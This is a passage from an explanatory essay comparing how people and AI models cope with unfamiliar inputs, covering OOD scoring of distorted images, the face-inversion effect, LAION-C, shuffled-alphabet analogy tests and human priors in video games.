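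All four of our cases would count as near transfer. Someone who looks at an upside-down face, a noisy photograph or a mirrored page is still recognising people, recognising objects or reading, and may be doing so in the same room and on the same day as the normal version of the task. None of the nine dimensions covers the orientation or quality of an image. The reversed bicycle differs from the normal one by a single gear, and riders can try both within minutes on the same path. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, attributes the difficulty of far transfer to having to extract a principle and notice that it applies when the context gives no hint. The cyclists didn't have to do this, because the researchers had told them what to do. Their difficulty was closer to what a National Academies report on learning calls negative transfer, in which earlier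 experience hurts performance on a related task. Similarity to a familiar task can therefore make a new task harder if the old skill and the new one conflict.

### By performance

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) propose to define what is out-of-distribution for people by how much worse people do on distorted pictures than on undistorted ones. This definition doesn't require any record of people's experience. Their data come from modelvshuman, a public collection of answers that people and models gave to distorted pictures from 16 categories. They used 14 subsets, with distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. Each condition is one distortion at one strength, and four people took part in each.

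The calculation starts with each person's accuracy a, written as a proportion, and converts it to a logit:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 95% has 2.94. The conversion is useful because accuracies on clear pictures bunch up just below 100%, and logits spread them out. The OOD score is then a statistic called Glass's delta:

OOD score = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures

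The standard deviation measures how much people vary on ordinary, undistorted pictures. It is therefore the same for every distortion, however much people vary on the distorted pictures.

In an invented example, people have a mean logit of 2.94 (95%) on clear pictures and 1.39 (80%) on blurred ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. The score is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −3.1. If the people had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.28, the same drop would have given −5.5. The score therefore depends on how much the reference group varies as well as on the size of the drop. In the real data, the baseline has a mean logit of 2.14 (about 89%) and a standard deviation of 0.28. With 16 categories, guessing would give a score of about −17.

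Xu and colleagues compared people's accuracy in 65 distorted conditions with 28 accuracies on undistorted pictures. They could not distinguish seven of the conditions from this baseline: quarter turns in either direction, sketches, the weakest blur, the weakest phase scrambling (which disturbs the arrangement of a picture's light and dark patterns), and two mild eidolon distortions. This does not show that the seven were as easy as undistorted pictures, especially with four people per condition. Four of them would have differed from the baseline under the common 5% criterion, but the researchers used a stricter 1% criterion. Accuracy on pictures from the noise test with the noise level set to zero differed from the baseline, so something other than noise may have affected those scores.

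The researchers then fitted a statistical model that sorts the scores into clusters, and four clusters described them best:

- The reference regime contains undistorted and lightly distorted pictures.
- In the near-OOD regime, accuracy is moderately lower.
- In the far-OOD regime, accuracy drops further, and how fast it drops depends on the type of distortion. This cluster is the least compact, probably because few conditions fall into it.
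- In the extreme-OOD regime, people do no better than chance. It contains exactly the 11 conditions in which the researchers found no sign of above-chance accuracy.

Blur of a certain strength, a filter that leaves only fine detail and an eidolon distortion produced very different pictures but lowered human accuracy by about the same amount. People's error patterns also depended more on how difficult the pictures were than on the type of distortion.

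Of our four cases, noisy photographs fit this definition most easily. Xu and colleagues tested uniform noise, not salt-and-pepper noise, but the adults in Huber and colleagues' experiment got 53% right under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, which would score about −7.2 against Xu and colleagues' baseline. The same noise would be much less new at weaker levels. The orientation data cover objects but not faces, and objects turned fully upside down differed from the baseline.

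Mirrored text is harder to classify. Most readers can work it out given enough time, so their accuracy may hardly change even though they read much more slowly. A score based on accuracy alone would miss the slowdown. The reversed bicycle raises a different problem, because if every cyclist always succeeds on the normal bicycle, the baseline accuracy is 100% and its logit is infinite. Researchers would have to use another measure, such as how much the handlebars wobble.

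### Is the performance definition circular?

If a distortion counts as new to people only when they do badly on it, no experiment could find people robust to novelty, because any distortion they handled well would not count as new. People may have handled the quarter turns well because human vision is robust to rotation or because they often see objects lying on their sides. The OOD score would be the same in either case.

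Xu and colleagues use the score to calibrate difficulty so that they can compare the errors of people and models. The objection would be fatal if they were using it to measure human robustness. Their comparison needs conditions in which people make enough errors to compare but can still recognise something. Near 100% accuracy there are hardly any errors, and at chance most errors are random guesses. The definition also doesn't determine how well a model will do, so a model can do better or worse than people at any level.

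Sorting by difficulty changed the results. Among 31 models, the errors of convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, were more human-like than those of vision transformers in the near-OOD regime but less human-like in the far-OOD regime. An average over both regimes would hide this reversal. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like, but people agreed with each other more than with any model. The ranking may not hold for current multimodal systems, which are a newer generation than these image models.

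Using the score to praise human vision raises the same circularity. Xu and colleagues write that human accuracy is more stable across types of distortion than model accuracy. Within a regime, some of this stability comes from how the conditions were sorted. If we select conditions because people find them about equally hard, almost any other observer will look less stable on them. If the researchers had sorted the conditions by one model's accuracy, people might have looked less stable than that model.

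### Why upside-down faces are harder than upside-down houses

The face-inversion effect, an unusually large drop in how well people recognize faces when the faces are upside down, is evidence that people don't always do badly on unfamiliar things and well on familiar ones. If they did, poor performance would be a reliable sign of novelty, and the circularity would matter less.

In his 1969 study, Yin chose four kinds of picture that people normally see only one way up: faces, houses, airplanes and a stick figure in motion. The 26 participants looked at each picture for three seconds, then saw pairs of pictures and had to say which one of each pair they had seen before. The pictures were either upright in both parts or upside down in both. Each kind of picture had 12 pairs per orientation, so guessing would produce six errors on average. The last column gives Glass's delta for the error counts,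 with a minus sign for a loss.

| Pictures | Errors, upright | Errors, upside down | Glass's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 | −3.2 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 | −0.7 |
| Stick figures | 2.35 | 3.27 | −0.7 |
| Airplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 | −0.1 |

By the performance definition, upside-down faces are much newer to people than upside-down houses. By the record of what people have seen, upside-down houses are probably newer, because everyone sometimes sees a face upside down and hardly anyone sees a house that way. The participants also made more errors with upright airplanes than with upside-down houses, so the usual orientation did not guarantee that a picture would be easy to remember.

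Yin ran a third experiment to test a simpler explanation, that inversion does most harm to whatever is easiest upright. It compared drawings of faces with drawings of faceless figures in period costume. The costumes were easier than the faces when upright, but inversion lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points for the faces and 3 for the costumes. However, accuracy on the costumes was close to 100%, which compresses differences in percentage points. Converted to logits, the average losses are 0.88 for faces and 0.52 for costumes, so the faces still lose more, but by a smaller ratio.

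Yin concluded that unfamiliar orientation affects everything and that a second, special factor affects only faces. His participants said they often remembered an upright face by a general impression, but none could do this with an upside-down one. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why faces are and are not special*, attribute the effect to expertise instead. They argue that people have learned a great deal about upright faces and cannot use that knowledge when a face is inverted. *Upside-down faces*, a review of experiments with healthy and brain-injured people, calls the evidence that people process inverted faces differently from upright ones "far from compelling".

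Whichever side is right, the loss depends on more than how rarely people see something upside down. If the expertise account is correct, the loss for faces is large because people have so much experience with upright ones. Similarly, cyclists struggle with the reversed bicycle because their skill at normal steering interferes. In both cases, people may do badly because of what they have learned well, as well as because the task is unfamiliar.

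### Which definition for which purpose

To show that people are robust to something new, researchers must establish that it is new without looking at how well people do on it. The record definition works best for this, if suitable recordings exist and researchers decide in advance what counts as the same kind of thing. Geirhos and colleagues make this sort of claim when they say that human vision had no exposure to many of their exact distortions. Where there are no recordings, researchers can use a reference group instead. They can ask participants whether they have seen such pictures before, and they can compare groups with different experience. For example, anaesthetists often see patients' faces upside down, so if upside-down faces are hard because people rarely see them, anaesthetists should find them easier than other people do.

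Surprise suits studies of how a person first reacts to a task, before any practice or explanation. It works poorly for a test with hundreds of similar items, because most of the surprise is gone after the first few. Distance of transfer suits experiments where researchers teach the skill themselves, so they know the situation in which it was learned. It is less helpful for skills people have picked up over a lifetime, such as recognising faces.

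The performance definition is the right one for comparing the errors of people and models at matched difficulty. "Human difficulty score" would be a less misleading name for what Xu and colleagues measure, because a low score can come from missing information, a conflict with an old skill or a lack of experience. None of the five definitions depends on what a designer knew in advance, unlike the AI researcher François Chollet's notion of novelty, which concerns what is new to both a system and its developer.

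## Are robustness tests new to people, to models or to both?

ImageNet's pictures are mostly clean, so a network trained only on them had little or no experience with heavy noise. When people recognised noisy pictures better than such a network, they seemed better at handling unfamiliar inputs. Models have since caught up with people on most of these tests, but their training sets have grown so much that the distortions may no longer be unfamiliar to them.

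### How the models caught up

For their 2018 comparison of people and neural networks, Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 answers, with five or six people in all but one of the twelve tests. People did only slightly better than the networks at low contrast, but their lead was larger with noise, blur, rotation and eidolons. The researchers argued that human vision must be generally robust, because someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. But most people have seen falling snow or leaves, so confetti may not be very new to them. The researchers also left open whether the networks failed because of their design, their training data or the way they learned.

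Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, with 90 people, 85,120 answers and 52 models. They used 17 sets of pictures, of which twelve came from the 2018 work. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs in the style of a painting, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The models' training sets ranged from about one million to about one billion pictures.

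The size of the training set had the largest effect on robustness. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did much better than those trained on ImageNet alone, and they also beat a more advanced design trained on one million pictures. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, was much more accurate than people on average across all 17 sets. Models did better than people on 12 of the sets, but people were still ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and the shape-texture conflicts. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have scored higher with more time.

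The models still made different mistakes from people. Accuracy alone can hide this. If two observers each get 95% of the pictures right, they are both right or both wrong on at least 90% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. By chance alone, we would expect 90.5%. Error consistency, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

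With 90% agreement, the two observers get a κ of about −0.05, slightly below chance. On the 12 sets where models beat people, the more robust models did not make more human-like mistakes, but on the other five sets, the more accurate models did.

Models with very different designs often failed on the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that models with similar training data learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that work on those data but not in general. They found some support for this. Two copies of one network trained on different datasets agreed less on which pictures they got wrong than two different networks trained on the same dataset did.

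### Did the tests stop being new?

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that larger training sets may have helped partly because they contained the test distortions. Their argument mainly concerns ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. ImageNet-C takes photographs from ImageNet's validation set and adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage such as compression, each at five strengths. For years it was the standard test of whether image classifiers could handle distortions they had not been trained on.

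Many newer models learn from LAION, a family of public datasets with hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar flaws. A model trained on LAION can therefore do well on ImageNet-C without generalising to anything new. Its ability to handle blur is still useful, but the networks of 2018 could also handle blur after training on blurred pictures.

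One comparison in the 2021 study shows how much the training pictures matter. Three versions of SimCLR, a method for learning from pictures without labels, were unusually good with pictures that were noisy, low in contrast or reduced to fine detail. To test whether learning without labels was the reason, the researchers compared SimCLR with ordinary networks that had learned with labels from pictures cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same way. These networks did just as well. Cropping, recolouring and blurring don't add noise, so exposure to the exact test distortion cannot fully explain the networks' success.

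Eidolons are probably rare on the web, so they are a better test of the exposure argument. If models improved only by seeing the test distortions in training, a larger training set should not help with eidolons. Yet all three eidolon sets were among the 12 on which models beat people in 2021. But in the Bern experiment with children, even the model with the most training pictures did much worse than adults under the strongest eidolon distortion. Exposure therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the models' progress.

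### Six distortions designed to be new

Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even in web-scale training sets:

- Mosaic divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with another picture of about the same average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways, moves the colour channels apart and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
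- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other pictures.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes the squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker.

Each distortion has five strengths. The researchers applied them to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, which gave 131,040 pictures. They tested 58 models and 19 university students. Each student classified 600 pictures, apparently 300 with each of two distortions, so the students gave 11,400 answers in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category.

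The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would give about 6%. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. EVA-G, which had the highest average in the published results table, was first trained on about 30 million images, and ViT-H on two billion from LAION. The last column shows ViT-H's scores before and after extra training on the six distortions.

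| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | ViT-H, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 51 | 58 | 28 | 49 | 45 → 81 |
| Vertical Lines | 44 | 55 | 19 | 54 | 51 → 94 |
| Glitched | 71 | 79 | 21 | 71 | 70 → 97 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53 | 63 | 23 | 97 | 88 → 98 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34 | 40 | 21 | 81 | 64 → 90 |
| Stickers | 29 | 36 | 7 | 53 | 25 → 67 |
| Average | 47 | 55 | 20 | 67 | 57 → 88 |

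The best models did far better than the best people on the last three distortions. The two groups were about equal on the first three, though people beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, averaged 54% and 50%, which put them between the average person and the best person. Both are several generations old, so current systems may score very differently.

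Li and colleagues conclude that models used to be much worse than people at OOD generalization and that the best ones are now as good or better, though they think these models succeed by different means. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and models may get the answer from what remains of the background. Error consistency (κ) between people and models reached at most about 0.45, which the researchers interpret as a large difference in behaviour. But only one person saw each picture, so we can't calculate how well people agree with each other on these pictures. In the Bern experiment, κ between age groups on noisy pictures averaged only 0.36.

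### How new were they to the models?

Three kinds of evidence support the claim that LAION-C is further from the LAION data than ImageNet-C is. One is the search for familiar distortions, which found that ImageNet-C's are easy to find in LAION. That makes ImageNet-C a poor test of novelty, but it doesn't prove that LAION-C's distortions are missing from the web. The researchers took inspiration for one of these, Glitched, from a public program that makes such pictures, so other people have presumably made some too.

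The researchers also compared the difficulty of the two tests, using versions with the same 16 categories. The models' scores levelled off on ImageNet-C, while many models still did badly on LAION-C. But a distortion can be hard without being new, which is also a problem with the performance definition for people. The researchers had also chosen distortions that challenged models in early trials, so the low scores were partly a result of that selection.

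The third kind of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures by the features that a network computes from them. Features are numbers that describe a picture's content and appearance. FID compares the averages of these numbers and how they vary. With a single feature, it would be

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages in the two collections and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

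FID measures how different two collections are overall, so it can't rule out that one contains a few pictures like those in the other. If one in 10,000 pictures in LAION-400M, the 400-million-picture version, were a mosaic, a model trained on it would have 40,000 mosaics to learn from, but they would hardly change the FID. The result is therefore evidence that such pictures are rare in LAION, but not that they are absent.

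The researchers gave ViT-H extra training to check whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise the objects. They trained it on more than 336,000 distorted pictures made from ImageNet's training photographs. Its average score rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the pictures do contain enough information, though perhaps only in cues that people don't use. The large gain also suggests that ViT-H had not already learned to handle these distortions from its two billion LAION pictures.

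A picture can also be new to a model that has already practised the skill it requires. EVA-G learned partly by masked image modelling, in which patches of a picture are hidden and the model has to fill them in. A picture covered in stickers poses a similar problem. Of the 16 image classifiers in the published results table, the four trained this way scored highest on Stickers. One of them, a BEiT-v2 model that had seen only ImageNet pictures, scored 44%, while ViT-H scored 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that masked training may explain the models' success with hidden objects. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two BEiT-v2 models did worst of all on Geometric Shapes.

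### How new were they to people?

Li and colleagues did not measure this. The students may well have seen mosaics made of small photographs on posters, and glitch effects in music videos or on a faulty screen. Asking them would have been easy, and would at least have shown which distortions many of them knew.

The researchers chose the Geometric Shapes distortion because even infants can perceive a partly hidden object as complete, and Luminance Checkerboard because human vision adapts to local differences in light. People deal with both problems every day, such as when they see a car behind a fence or a face in patchy shade. Yet these were two of the three distortions where the models led people by the most. Either everyday experience did not help much with such artificial versions, or it did but something else helped the models more.

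The students also got used to the distortions during the test, while the models did not learn. The two warm-up rounds used clean pictures and a different set of distortions, so that nobody could practise on the ones in the test. But someone who classifies 300 mosaics has plenty of time to learn what to look for, even without being told the right answers.

To compare brittleness, we would also need to know how much accuracy people and models each lost. The published results table gives the models' scores on clean ImageNet photographs but no clean score for people. People probably recognise nearly all clean pictures from 16 simple categories, so their loss was probably large. The experiment shows that the best models recognise objects in these pictures at least as well as students do. It doesn't show which of them copes better with something new, because there is evidence that the pictures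 were new to the models but none that they were new to the students.

### Shuffled alphabets

Letter-string analogies raise the same question about language models. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place forward. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems.

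Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether this ability depends on the familiar alphabet. They wrote new alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and others made of symbols. If *e* and *m* swap places, for example, *abcd* changes to *abcm*, and *ijkl* should change to *ijke*. The same question now has a different answer, as under concept shift, but the new alphabet was printed above each problem, so a solver could still work out the answer. A large loss of accuracy would therefore count as brittleness.

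They gave 14 problems each to 263 people recruited online, and also tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same whichever alphabet the problems used, while the models did much worse with new alphabets, especially with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

The difference was smaller on harder problems, which also involved changes such as a longer string or a reversed order. With one such change, people's accuracy fell substantially on the symbol alphabets too. With three, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%, and neither score varied much between alphabets. Scores that low could not fall much further, so people were clearly robust only on problems they found easy.

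Lewis and Mitchell say the new problems are probably unlike the models' training data, but they did not check this or measure how new the problems were to people. Hardly anyone can have used these exact alphabets before, but most people have often looked up the next item in a printed list, such as the next stop on a bus route. For people, the problems may therefore have required only applying a familiar skill to unfamiliar content.

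A second task in the same study, which used grids of digits with one entry missing, shows how hard it is to guess which changes will matter. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either people's or GPT-4's accuracy. When the researchers moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position in nine out of nine trials, so it had apparently understood the format.

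*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* compares 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four language models on analogy problems that use the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The researchers chose Greek partly because the children did not know it. But they gave the models the names of the letters (alpha, beta and so on) because the models could recite the Greek alphabet in that form, so Greek was already familiar to the models. The symbol list was a fairer choice, since the researchers considered it new in this role to both people and models.

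### Is the problem analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to this and a similar criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that a model has to work out each letter's position in a list to use a shuffled alphabet, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. GPT-4 might therefore understand the analogy but get the letters' positions wrong.

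They tested this with one thoroughly shuffled alphabet. Ninety-nine people did a version of the task in which letters moved by one place, and 97 did a version in which they moved by two. GPT-4 alone did clearly worse than people. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code did about as well as people, and it used the code only to find the letters' positions, without being told to. GPT-4 and people also made similar kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 had followed a different but valid rule in 46% of its wrong answers, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's data. In 2025 the journal *PNAS Nexus* published a peer-reviewed version of the reply by Webb and colleagues.

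The result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had merely memorised analogies in the normal alphabet. But the evidence that counting was the cause is weaker, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The researchers told the plain version to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned step by step, which could have helped by itself. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, so they could have missed a small difference between it and people.

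Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models directly which letter came before or after another in the new alphabets, and the models were usually right. A solver needs to look up only this for the simplest problems, although sorting a string requires several such steps. Difficulty with counting also doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4 did so much worse when the gap in the digit grid moved.

The two sides disagree partly about what the test should measure. Webb and colleagues see counting as a separate skill that gets in the way of measuring analogy, and think a fair test should remove it. Lewis and Mitchell wanted to know whether the models' success survives small changes to the task. Without code, GPT-4's success did not, so whatever the reason, it was brittle on this test even if it was competent at analogy.

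Results for newer models on shuffled alphabets are hard to find. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), which compares theories and programs, still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's results for this task. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models only on the normal alphabet, and they had trouble even with that. After two worked examples, they could usually move the last letter forward, but moving the first letter back was harder. One of them, Gemma, got that letter right only 24% of the time.

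The closest evidence on stronger models comes from number puzzles. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) tested o1 and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. When the range of values in the puzzles grew from 10 to 1,000, o1's accuracy fell from 88% to 86% and o3-mini's from 87% to 81%. Accuracy on the arithmetic rules fell further, from 80% to 68% for o1 and from 81% to 61% for o3-mini. This suggests that reasoning models can be fairly robust to a wider range of values overall and still struggle with one part of the task, but the comparison used only 100 puzzles and no shuffled alphabet.

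### Training data that outsiders can't check

Both sides of the alphabet dispute make claims about GPT's training data without having seen them. Lewis and Mitchell think their problems are unlikely to resemble those data, while Webb and colleagues find it implausible that their own original problems were already on the internet. Either claim may be right, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to check.

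The same uncertainty affects image models. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues noted that the boundary between familiar and OOD pictures is blurry for networks trained on large private datasets. One model they tested, CLIP, had learned from 400 million captioned pictures. They thought it had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than networks trained on ImageNet, but few eidolons. This is like guessing that a child has seen snow but not salt-and-pepper noise.

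Publishing a dataset only partly solves the problem. Looking through LAION-400M at one picture a second, eight hours a day, would take 38 years. Searching the captions for "blur" is much faster but can miss blurred pictures whose captions don't mention it. Still, a model's developer usually has the files and can search them in other ways or train a second model without the pictures in question, neither of which is possible with a person's past.

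## How do people do when prior knowledge stops helping?

Researchers can change a task so that certain past experiences stop helping, even though they can't raise a person again without those experiences. This lets them examine the common claim that people learn a new video game in minutes and a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while machines need far more practice for both.

### Twenty hours behind the wheel

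The driving claim comes from LeCun, and his figures look like rules of thumb rather than measurements. In an interview in O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN*, he says that a person can learn to drive in 15 hours without crashing into anything, while a car using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) would first have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times. In an essay in *Interviews & Essays*, he says that people learn to drive "fairly safely" in 20 hours and that reinforcement learning needs millions of hours. In his 2024 lecture, he specifies that the learner is 17 years old.

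LeCun's explanation, reported in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), is that the teenager already has a great deal of background knowledge, which people and animals acquire by observing the world. A new driver who has never driven on snow still knows that snow is slippery. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* considers such comparisons unfair and describes the teenager as merely "fine-tuned" on driving, a term for giving an already trained model a short extra round of training. At 12 waking hours a day, a 17-year-old has spent about 74,000 hours seeing and moving, and driving practice adds less than 0.03% to that.

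The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the teenager needs less data even if we count all those years. He estimates that 16 years of experience are still 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars. We can check this roughly with the mileages in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is nearly 5,000 times the teenager's waking hours, which fits Patel's estimate. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads are only about 95 times those hours, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. We are assuming that an hour of childhood provides as much data as an hour of driving, and that the companies train on every mile.

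The researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the same essay, agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's entire training data is unfair. But he argues that no general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, because otherwise somebody would have built a self-driving car that way. Samuel Knoche, who wrote the essay, gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-learning program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried either approach, so we can't tell from the driving example how much earlier experience helps the teenager learn quickly.

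### One game in ten versions

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built games that hide the clues people normally rely on. A prior here is anything a player assumes about the world before the first move.

Forty people played a small game in which a robot has to climb to a princess. They finished in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 keyboard inputs. Another forty people played the same game with new textures, so that the ladders and fire no longer looked like ladders and fire. They took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

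The main experiment used a larger game. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink slime, and every death sends the player back to the start. For each version, the researchers recruited 120 people online, gave them up to 30 minutes, and paid them a dollar for finishing. They told the players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them what the goal was. Each person played only one version, and the shortest route to the door was the same in every version.

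The table gives averages for the human players. "States" are the different game situations a player passed through. The larger game was too hard for the learning program, so the last column shows how long the program took on similar versions of the small game, relative to the original.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | States | Program, small game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 | – |
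| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 | no significant difference |
| Misleading objects (slime as coins, key as spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 | not tested |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 | no significant difference |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 | no significant difference |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 | nearly twice as long |
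| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 | not tested |
| Screen turned 90°, so things fall sideways | about 3 | more | more | not tested |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more | more | not tested |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 | not tested |

The players' routes show how the clues helped. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. But plain blocks still stood out from the background, so players could guess they were worth visiting. The decoys removed that advantage too, and the average time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes.

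The textured versions hid affordances, the actions an object allows, such as climbing a ladder. Players were slow until they found one ladder, after which they could recognise the others and moved much faster. When every ladder looked different, they stayed slow to the end. Dubey and colleagues therefore consider specific knowledge about keys or spikes less important than general assumptions, such as that distinct objects matter and that similar things behave alike. This ranking is tentative because it is based on a single game. The researchers add that infants seem to acquire the more important assumptions earlier.

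With all these clues hidden, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25. The true average time may be more than 20 minutes, since those who gave up were probably among the slowest.

### Hidden clues or a confusing picture?

All these versions share the same layout and reward, so a player with no expectations about how things look should take about as long on a repainted game as on the original. If people take longer, the new appearance must be responsible. But a screen full of textures and decoys may also be harder to see, so even someone who knew exactly what a ladder looked like might take longer to find one.

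Dubey and colleagues used the learning program to check for this. It had never seen a key or a ladder before training, so hiding their meaning should make no difference to it, while a more complicated picture might. The time it took did not change significantly in three of the four versions. The researchers concluded that people had slowed down because they lost their priors rather than because the pictures were more complex.

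This check is weak. The program played a smaller game, and the averages cover only five runs per version, all of them successful, so they would not show whether it failed more often on one version. More importantly, a picture that is easy for a network to process can be hard for a person to see, and vice versa, as the experiments with noisy pictures showed. A better check would be to tell people the rules and show them which textures are ladders before they play. Any remaining slowdown would come from the difficulty of seeing or steering.

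Although the program had no past experience, its design also favoured some games over others. It slowed down when similar things stopped looking alike, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to its convolutional network. Such a network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the picture, so it tends to treat things that look alike in the same way.

Reversing the arrow keys leaves the picture unchanged, so visual complexity can't explain why people took about three minutes instead of 1.8. But this version conflicts with an old habit, as the reversed bicycle does, rather than simply removing knowledge. The misleading objects also conflict with what people have learned, and people took longer with them than with plain blocks. Some of the time lost in these two versions therefore comes from wrong expectations, whereas plain blocks slow people down mainly by giving them fewer expectations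 to use.

Wrong expectations can also hurt people's performance in a game that looks ordinary. In another small test, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Fifteen minutes of Atari

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly compared people and machines on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned 49 of them from the screen and the score alone, and did about as well as a professional games tester. The tester had practised each game for two hours. A later version, Double DQN, trained on 200 million frames per game, which is 920 hours of play, or 460 times as long as the tester practised.

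In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recorded how people improve on four of these games. Participants had never played the game they were given, and knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. They did better than random play within a minute, and within a few minutes they passed the scores that Double DQN had reached after 115 hours. In three of the four games, they reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. The learning curves somewhat overstate how well people did, because they show each player's best score so far, while the tester's score was an average. Tsividis and colleagues also concede that comparing early scores is unfair, since people start with a working visual system and the network has to learn to see.

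They then tried to find out what makes people so fast at one of the games, *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. One group played a version with the animals blurred beyond recognition. Another read the original instruction manual, and a third watched a fairly good player for 86 seconds.

| Group | People | Average score in the first game | 95% confidence interval |
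|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Animals blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |
| Watched someone play | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |

Watching a demonstration for less than a minute and a half tripled players' first score, and reading the manual raised it fivefold. Without help, players needed about five minutes to reach a similar level. Copying moves could explain the gain from watching but not the gain from the manual, so Tsividis and colleagues think that people build a mental model of how the game works and use it to plan. Double DQN had no way to learn from a manual or a demonstration.

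Blurring the animals in *Frostbite* made no significant difference, whereas plain blocks more than doubled the time in the key-and-door game. These results are compatible because the blur hid much less, leaving the water, ice floes and igloo recognisable. Knowing about keys also tells a player what to do with the door, but knowing about birds is of little use in *Frostbite*, where they push the player around. How much prior knowledge helps depends on how closely the game follows real-world rules.

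### Where game-learning programs stand now

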